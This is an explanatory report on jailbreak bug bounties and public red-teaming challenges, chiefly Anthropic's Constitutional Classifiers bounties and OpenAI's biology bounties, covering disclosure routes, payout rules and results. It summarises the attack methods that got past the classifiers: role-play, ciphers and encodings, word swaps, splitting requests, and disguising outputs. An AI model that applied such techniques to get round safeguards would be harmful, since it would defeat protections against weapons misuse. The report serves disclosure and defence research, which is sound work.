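# Jailbreak bug bounties and public red-teaming challenges as disclosure channels

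## Jailbreaks, bug bounties and the routes to disclosure

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces output the developer meant to block. Since about 2024, a few AI developers have paid outsiders to report jailbreaks privately, and other organisations run public competitions in which many people attack models under set rules for prizes or rank. Both practices come from software security, where bug bounties (offers to pay for reported flaws that meet stated conditions) are routine. It is less clear how well bounties suit jailbreaks, which differ from software flaws in how they spread and what it takes to fix them. The conditions for payment also influence which jailbreaks people look for.

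### What a jailbreak is, and what it is not

Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and some try to remove dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning). They also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check prompts and outputs and block those that look harmful. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a passage from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute that names all of these safeguards. People can often get past them through wording alone. Business Standard's *Explained* lists the usual approaches, including asking the model to play a role, disguising the request with odd spellings or a translation, and starting with innocent questions that gradually lead to the forbidden one.

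Jailbreaks vary greatly in reach. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user consistently bypass safety measures across a wide range of topics. In practice, Anthropic counted a technique as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Developers choose this threshold themselves, so two developers could disagree about whether the same technique is universal.

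A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific request or behaviour. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rates even harmful narrow jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. This is plausible when an attack has many stages that would each need a separate jailbreak, but less reassuring when the danger lies in a single answer.

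People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the second term, has complained. In his definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection works by joining untrusted text to an application developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the user's role. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the forbidden output. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of hostile text, on a web page for instance, that hijacks an AI agent acting for them and makes it leak data or do something harmful.

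An ordinary security bug is in the code or configuration of a website, app or server, and may have nothing to do with a model's answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers such bugs, such as misconfigurations and flaws that give users more privileges than they should have. It excludes adversarial testing of models and directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address.

### How a software bounty works

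The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. A bounty adds a payment for validated reports.

The person who discovers a flaw starts by writing it up. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, with the steps to reproduce it, a proof of concept (a working demonstration) and any plans to publish. It promises to acknowledge the report within three business days. The company's staff then check that the flaw is real and rate it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programmes, and bases its initial ratings on Bugcrowd's standard table of bug types and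 priorities. OpenAI has sole discretion to raise or lower a rating according to likelihood or impact, but must give the researcher a detailed explanation for a downgrade. It promises credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration.

More severe findings earn larger payments. When OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, it offered $200 to $20,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company offered up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding. Finders have little bargaining power because both OpenAI and Anthropic require unconditional disclosure. Someone who asks for money first, or threatens to publish, loses the legal protection (safe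 harbour) that the companies offer to researchers acting in good faith.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately, the developer gets time to repair the flaw, and publication follows after the fix or at an agreed deadline. Programs differ in who controls the publication date. OpenAI requires confidentiality until its security team gives permission, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. Under the rules in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports from 1 December 2026 onwards that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and 7 since the reward. Because the 30 days start at the fix, a slow repair delays publication.

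The non-profit evaluator Transluce starts the countdown to disclosure earlier, when it notifies the developer of a flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which treats universal jailbreaks like security vulnerabilities, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days if the system is publicly available, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort. Only this last arrangement sets a deadline that the developer cannot extend on its own.

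### What a finder can do with a jailbreak

Someone who has found a working jailbreak has more choices than a bounty programme's rules might suggest.

| Route | Who learns of it, and when | What the finder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Everyone on the same day, including the developer and would-be misusers | Attention, and perhaps a hurried fix |
| Report unpaid | The developer first; the public later, if at all | The chance of a fix, sometimes credit |
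| Report for a bounty | The developer and any platform it uses; others when the terms allow | Money, if the finding meets the payout rule |
| Enter a competition | The organiser on submission; developers and the public as the rules provide | Prize money, rank, reputation |
| Tell a third party, such as a government | That body first; the developer when someone passes the finding on | An outside judgement, and more pressure for a fix |
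| Sell to misusers | The buyer; the developer perhaps only after misuse | Money, with legal risk |
| Keep it | Nobody, until another finder reaches the same flaw | Private use, and no dealings with the developer |

Private disclosure routes are patchier than they look in the table. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Even where a channel exists, researchers may not know about it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and blamed confusing channels for a poor reporting culture in which many jailbreaks end up on social media. They give no count of such posts, so their explanation is informed opinion.

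Unpaid reports can also go unanswered. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an email that Barton-Cooper sent in October 2025 to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Both writers are safety researchers who have reported jailbreaks to developers. The email reported a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of seriously harmful answers, but the only response was automated. This is one case, told by the person the company ignored, but it shows that a finder who reports responsibly risks getting no real reply. Anthropic's unpaid channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), that finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and that they may tell other affected developers.

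Bounties pay participants but usually require them to be admitted to the programme and sign an NDA. Competitions are easier to enter and can offer substantial prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the new edition of Gray Swan's Arena, where entrants attack models from leading developers.

A jailbreak finding that reaches a government can lead to much more than a patch. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after it learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

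Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer when several have the same flaw. They attribute this to a lack of legal protection and infrastructure. Probing a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that safe harbour clearly applies where security programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI, however, extends safe harbour to research on model issues that follows its policy, even though its security bounty does not pay for jailbreaks.

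### Why software practice does not carry over cleanly

The main difficulty in treating jailbreaks like software bugs is fixing them. OpenAI says it excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty because model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer repairs a software bug by changing the faulty code, and legitimate users normally notice nothing. To block a jailbreak, the developer often has to retrain a classifier, which must separate harmless requests from dangerous ones even though there is no sharp boundary between them. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. The classifier it retrained after the Amazon finding blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's own figures, but also flags more harmless requests from other users during routine coding and debugging.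 That rate was measured on one specific technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a reworded version.

By contrast, when US government testers found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on the web for its user, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. British government testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of the same product and of GPT-5, which led to a mix of product changes, policy enforcement and classifier training.

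Still, "cannot be directly fixed" looks too strong. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within eighteen days of the government's order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's position that such fixes need long-term effort, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. How long a fix takes probably depends on the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that has no near-term mitigation because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model. A fixed disclosure deadline suits jailbreaks that can be fixed quickly, but it could be dangerous when a fix takes longer.

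A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a software patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage because anyone can download and run those models. In such cases, Transluce makes an exception to its publication rule for dangerous details, since no one can recall the copies.

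Most jailbreaks are just text, so anyone who reads a working one can paste it in, whereas using a published software flaw often requires the skill to write attack code. Ready-made attack code circulates too, and some jailbreaks need skilled prompting and many retries before they work. But readers can use the simplest jailbreaks almost immediately, which makes publishing them before a fix harder to defend.

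The same jailbreak text may also work on several developers' models. Software has a similar problem when many products share a flawed component, and coordinators like CERT/CC exist partly to deal with it. For jailbreaks, it is still mostly up to the finder to notify each developer. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers repeatedly asked them where to report flaws affecting several developers, and the answer was often several systems, each with its own form. Their tool, FLARE-AI, produces one standard report that a finder can send to several recipients. A report submitted to one company's bounty goes only to that company, and if the bounty's NDA also stops the finder from warning other developers, their models can remain vulnerable.

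### From exclusion to payment

OpenAI's bounty, which opened on 11 April 2023, excluded model safety issues. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many earlier bounties had specifically excluded jailbreaks. The resulting article, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, published on 8 August 2024, stated that no technology company had a formalised process to pay independent researchers for safety flaws in chatbot outputs. However, in the announcement that Axios was covering, Anthropic said that it already ran an invitation-only programme with the bounty platform HackerOne to reward reports of safety issues in its released models. The new bounty was for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system that the company had not yet deployed.

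In 2025 Anthropic announced a second bounty, on an updated set of classifiers, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. By September of that year OpenAI also had a bounty, and the two British government bodies described the new programmes as a potentially useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

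Since then, developers have continued to pay for only some kinds of report. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for prompt injections if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks remained out of scope, except in periodic private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks, announced on 30 June, takes reports from anyone but pays nothing. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among frontier developers, had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks; Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft scale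 for rating jailbreaks across companies and was taking comments until 21 December.

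## Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks and its 2025 public challenge

Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks all test one kind of defence, which the company calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as two classifiers placed around the model. The first checks the user's prompt. The second scores the answer while the model is writing it, and stops the output once the score passes a set threshold. The classifiers are named after the "constitution" that Anthropic's researchers write to train them, a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example prompts and answers for each category. Software translates and paraphrases these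 examples and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers train the classifiers on the result.

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless questions, so a claim that nobody broke the system means little without the refusal rate. Anthropic can retrain a classifier against a reported jailbreak by having a language model generate many variants of the attack as training examples. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this substantially reduces the success of similar attacks and helps somewhat less against dissimilar ones.

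Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks because the attacker it worries about most is a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person would need detailed help with most steps of a long process, from a source reliable enough to trust without checking. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough, and says it is uncertain how likely that is.

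### The prototype test

The first of these bounties, announced in August 2024, offered up to $15,000, and about 800 people applied. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score their answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, all but six of them through the public announcement. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) received ten forbidden CBRN questions and a description of the system's architecture. They had to find one technique that made the model answer all ten.

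To decide whether an answer was harmful enough to pay for, the researchers first put each question to a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse. A language model picked out specific details that recurred in the helpful-only model's answers, and these formed a grading rubric. A grader model then counted how many rubric items appeared in a red teamer's submission, after decoding or translating it if necessary. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

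None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. The researchers threw out 28 as invalid, off-topic or superseded, and nine of the rest passed on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, instead of half as much, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

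Anthropic paid out $95,000, almost $3,000 of it in fees for a survey about hours worked. The bounty rose with the number of questions answered, so most of the money presumably went to partial results. The widely quoted figure of 3,000 hours of attacks reflects the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it on participants' own reports of their hours.

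The highest-scoring reports exposed a weakness in the grading. Most of them relied on rewording the forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, or on getting answers so long that they happened to include checklist items. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and judged them much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. They conclude that the attackers had targeted the evaluation, the weakest part of the set-up, rather than the classifiers. This is probably right about the top reports, but it also means that the scores measure dangerous help only roughly. Anthropic used the same kind of scoring in every later round.

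One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count it against the classifiers. An attacker would not care whether the flaw was in the classifier or the software, and the researchers say that a test should cover both as deployed.

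The larger reservation is that the prototype could not have been sold as a product, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then built an updated version that refused far less often. The company's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

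On 3 February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited the public to break it. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and participants learned from an automatic grader whether they had passed. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

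Participants had held more than 300,000 chats with the system by the time the demo closed on 10 February, and Anthropic put their total effort at about 3,700 hours. It reported 339 participants, but its results chart shows the same number passing the first level, and the safeguards report describes the 339 as people who had got past the classifiers on the first question. The count therefore omits people who tried and failed at level one, so "four out of 339" is a success rate among people who had already shown some skill.

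Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, posted that someone had now passed them all but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). In the last two days of the challenge, four entrants passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic paid $55,000, more than the $30,000 it had announced. Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000 prize for being the first to pass all eight levels. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won $20,000 for being the first to pass with a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana also passed every level but qualified for neither prize. Anthropic paid them anyway in recognition of their effort, and the total implies that they received $25,000 between them.

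Anthropic called Senft-Grupp's technique borderline-universal. He had to feed parts of the answer into the prompt to pass the last question, and he also had to change the technique substantially for some of the other questions. The entries by Tagliabue and Aldana were further from universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes Tagliabue and Aldana as using multiple individual jailbreaks to get through the eight levels.

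Anthropic described the most successful types of attack only in general terms. Participants used ciphers and encodings to get answers past the output classifier, set up role-play scenarios, and swapped dangerous words for harmless ones. The company also listed prompt injection, apparently in a looser sense than Willison's, since the user was always the attacker in this challenge. Most of these methods were already well known. The output classifier received only the answer, so it was unlikely to recognise a dangerous answer written in a code that the user had defined in the prompt. Anthropic later redesigned the system to fix this weakness.

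The safeguards report includes figures on effort that were not in the first announcement. Each of the four winning entries took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Even with a technique that had worked on seven questions, the winners needed at least three hours of active work on the eighth. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

Anthropic also concluded that the winning jailbreaks had yielded less information than an unguarded (helpful-only) model would give. On seven of the eight questions, the answers scored between about 60% and 75% of the helpful-only average. On the second question, they scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model (4.8 against 4.4), which does not fit the report's statement that helpful-only scores were "consistently much higher". The report acknowledges that participants moved on to the next level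 as soon as they passed, so the scores do not measure how much they could have extracted.

The grader refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for question four. Anthropic calculated that better processing would have changed 0.26% of all gradings. It regraded the work of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight, and the winners stayed the same.

Anthropic noted that the demo was easier to break than a live product in two ways. A real attacker has no grader and can only test an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. Both points are fair, so a universal jailbreak found in the challenge shows that the classifiers can fail, but is little evidence of how long an attacker could keep using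 one before Anthropic noticed.

### Why the prototype held and the demo fell

More people attacked the demo, which was open to anyone, than the prototype (at least 339, against 183). That doesn't seem to explain why the demo was broken, because the total effort was no greater. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demo, compared with a mean estimate of 4,720 hours for the prototype.

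The demo was also not graded more leniently than the prototype. The prototype's pass mark was half the helpful-only average. According to Anthropic's published scores, the demo's pass mark ranged from 42% to 91% of that average and was above half on seven of the eight questions.

The refusal rate is a better explanation, because a classifier that blocks 44% of ordinary conversations leaves an attacker very few innocent-looking wordings that will get through. Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate for the demo, but the updated chemical-weapons classifiers in the paper raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

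Feedback probably mattered too. Prototype participants got one retry per report, while demo participants could return to the grader repeatedly, and the winners clearly did. The questions also went from ten about four kinds of weapon in the prototype to eight about one kind in the demo, so a technique had to work on fewer and less varied questions. Because Anthropic changed all of these things at once, nobody can tell from these two tests how much each contributed. Participants found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, but that system was never going to be deployed.

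### From a pre-launch round to a standing bounty

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the stricter protections its policy requires for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a CBRN weapon. It opened an invitation-only bounty round to test its classifiers before the release (Anthropic, 2025). The round offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and started with people who had taken part in the earlier programme. It closed on 18 May. Four days later participants moved to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4 itself, and Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, as long as they concerned biological threats.

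Anthropic published little about what the May round found. It wrote that its bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had effective remedies for all of them. It did not say how many there were or how it had tested the remedies. It expected to adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness.

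Anthropic made the bounty permanent when it released Opus 4, with rewards at that time ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. It calculated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. Unlike a short contest, the permanent bounty also lets Anthropic test its offline monitoring, a slower and more powerful set of classifiers that look for jailbreaks after they happen. Anthropic knows that bounty participants are attacking the system, so it can run the monitoring on their traffic and see how many of them it detects. Anthropic also hoped the bounty would bring in jailbreaks that finders might otherwise have kept to themselves, sold or shared.

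Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), last updated on 16 March 2026, sets a maximum payment of $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Applications are open all year, and accepted applicants must sign an NDA. They get free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful biology questions. The main programme excludes chemical, radiological and nuclear questions, which earlier rounds had covered. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to base the payment on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it has sole discretion over what qualifies.

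### Attacks on the later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the bounty results for four successive systems. Attackers had found two general ways around the original design. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier would not flag it. Both methods reduced the model's performance. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that a better attack might reduce performance less.

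Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which judges an answer together with its prompt. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage that passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity. That version refused 0.05% of live traffic in a month of trials.

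Red teamers again had to get the model to answer eight CBRN questions. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five questions.

| System | Model it guarded | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
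| Original two-classifier design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the original design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The original design guarded the same model as in the May 2025 round, so its row probably includes what participants found then.

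In its summary of the paper, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic stressed that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the production version, but the counts behind this are small. If the production version had been exactly as weak as the original design, 198,000 queries would have turned up about one universal jailbreak on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. The drop in high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence, though a system no stronger than the original would still have shown one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat the queries as independent tries, which is crude. The trend across all four systems points towards real improvement, but the last row on its own doesn't establish much.

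Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a winning report therefore showed only what those participants had managed under the bounty's terms.

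Anthropic also changed the terms for the last two systems. It raised the maximum bounty from $25,000 to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and added a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. These changes should have made participants more likely to find universal jailbreaks, which counts in favour of the newer classifiers, but they also make the rows of the table harder to compare.

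### Hard cases for the word "universal"

Anthropic has not always applied the word "universal" in the same way, so whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak depends partly on which usage is meant.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain, but their test required success on all ten questions. A technique that unlocked nine would surely have met the definition, yet it would have failed the test. Cunningham and colleagues later paraphrased the definition as a majority of the target queries. By that standard, the nine prototype reports that passed on more than six questions would also have counted, at least if answers with half the detail were accepted. Willison objected at the time of the test that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

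Sharma and colleagues partly address this by modeling a weapon project as a chain of steps. They give the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red teamer. If partial answers are worthless, such an attacker gets through a ten-step process 0.6% of the time, which supports treating six out of ten as a failure. But the same calculation gives an attacker with nine out of ten a 35% chance, so requiring a perfect score groups a near-complete break with a much weaker one. In practice, which question was missing would also matter a great deal. If the answer is in a textbook, the attacker has lost almost nothing, but if it concerns the step where most attempts fail, the jailbreak may be useless.

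A correct but vague answer is easier to classify, at least in principle. The definition requires highly detailed and specific information because the non-expert Anthropic has in mind couldn't fill in the gaps. But the grader counts details and can't determine whether they add up to usable instructions. A long, rambling answer can pass, as several did in the prototype test, while a short answer giving the one fact a trained chemist lacks would fail. The bonus for more detailed answers encourages finders to submit fuller ones, but fullness is still measured by how many of the listed details an answer includes.

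The result of the February challenge depended on how to classify the remaining hard case, a technique that must be adapted for each question. HackerOne described a universal jailbreak as a single input that works consistently. The paper's definition is looser and covers any prompting approach, including an automated one. The looser definition makes more sense, because an attacker whose script rewrites the prompt for each question has in effect removed the safeguards. A technique should be judged by how much the adaptation demands of the attacker. A patient person can spend an hour rewording a prompt, but feeding in part of the answer, as Senft-Grupp did on the last question, requires knowledge that a non-expert wouldn't have. Anthropic was right to mark his entry down for that reason.

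Anthropic wrote in its safeguards report that universality and detail lie on "a continuous spectrum", and it pays on a sliding scale accordingly. The challenge prizes had no such scale, and the borderline entry earned money only because Anthropic chose to go beyond its announced terms.

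## OpenAI's biology bounties and the duty of confidentiality

OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks works on the same principle as Anthropic's. Vetted outsiders get a set of dangerous questions, and the company pays for a technique that makes the model answer all of them. OpenAI has told the public far less than Anthropic about what its participants found, and the participants can't disclose it themselves because they sign an NDA, as Anthropic's do. Neither company's published terms include an end date for the confidentiality, which is unusual by the standards of software security.

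### Four rounds

OpenAI announced the first round on 17 July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which it had already released. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants had to send their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited biology red teamers from its own trusted list. From 29 July, participants looked for a single prompt that would get the agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety in a new chat with no earlier messages. Later rounds kept this format but changed the details.

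| Round | Model in scope | Test | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Second prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000, first finder only | $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts |
| August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000, first finder only | $10,000 on the same terms |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | Five biology questions | $25,000, first finder only; raised to $50,000 in July | None |
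| July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6 | A "predefined biosafety challenge" | $50,000 | None |

In every round OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the prompt had to work "without prompting moderation". This presumably means that a finder has to get past the automated checks that OpenAI runs alongside the model, as well as the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept this condition but dropped the chemistry questions and halved the total to five. Other things being equal, five questions are easier to pass than ten, and passing them is weaker evidence that a technique works on everything. The 2026 program also removed the prize for teams that needed several prompts, so any payment to them is now at OpenAI's discretion.

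In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, more than Anthropic's maximum of $35,000. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI promised to tell participants about later changes in scope, so outsiders may not know whether the bounty now covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

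In each of its first three rounds, OpenAI asked for "one universal jailbreaking prompt". Read literally, this would exclude a program that rewrites the prompt for each question, which Anthropic's looser definition allows. OpenAI may be more flexible in practice. OpenAI's announcements also don't define what counts as successfully answering a question, whereas Anthropic has published its pass mark.

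### What OpenAI has published about the results

OpenAI does not appear to have published results for any of these rounds. Its announcements don't name winners or give the number of participants, the number of reports, or how many questions the best attempt passed.

One hint about whether anyone had won the GPT-5.5 reward is that OpenAI doubled it in July for the last 18 days of testing. Until then, the $25,000 was only for the first universal jailbreak, so doubling it would have been pointless if someone had already won, unless OpenAI had also dropped the first-finder condition. The July announcement does not repeat that condition, so perhaps nobody had won, or perhaps the rule had changed.

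OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day as that announcement, describes other jailbreak testing in some detail. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before the launch.

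The card also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had more help than a real attacker would, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

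The card's account of safeguards contains nothing comparable from the biology bounty. For biology, it mainly reports how often the model refuses and how much the monitoring system catches, which was 94.8% of the high-risk activity in OpenAI's own test set. Because OpenAI chose the examples, that figure doesn't measure how well the system withstands a skilled person who keeps adapting the attack in the hope of winning $50,000, which the bounty could test. OpenAI later cited "internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of its evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but that phrase may or may not include the bounty.

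Anthropic's figures for its own bounty show that a company can publish more without helping attackers much, and OpenAI itself described the British institute's findings in some detail. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen to stay silent about its biology bounty rather than had to, although biology does call for more caution.

### The public Safety Bug Bounty

Most people who find a jailbreak in an OpenAI product will not be members of the biology programme. They might turn to the public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened in March 2026, but it pays for other kinds of findings. It accepts reports of prompt injection, and of AI agents carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale or doing something else that could plausibly cause material harm. It also covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls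 against automated use.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported that a problem qualifies only if there is a clear set of steps that would address it, a rule that accounts for many of the exclusions. OpenAI told researchers that the programme's goal was "to reward for bug fixes" and that it could not pay for requests for general improvements. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reported that OpenAI also rejects issues that are easy to find or already widely known.

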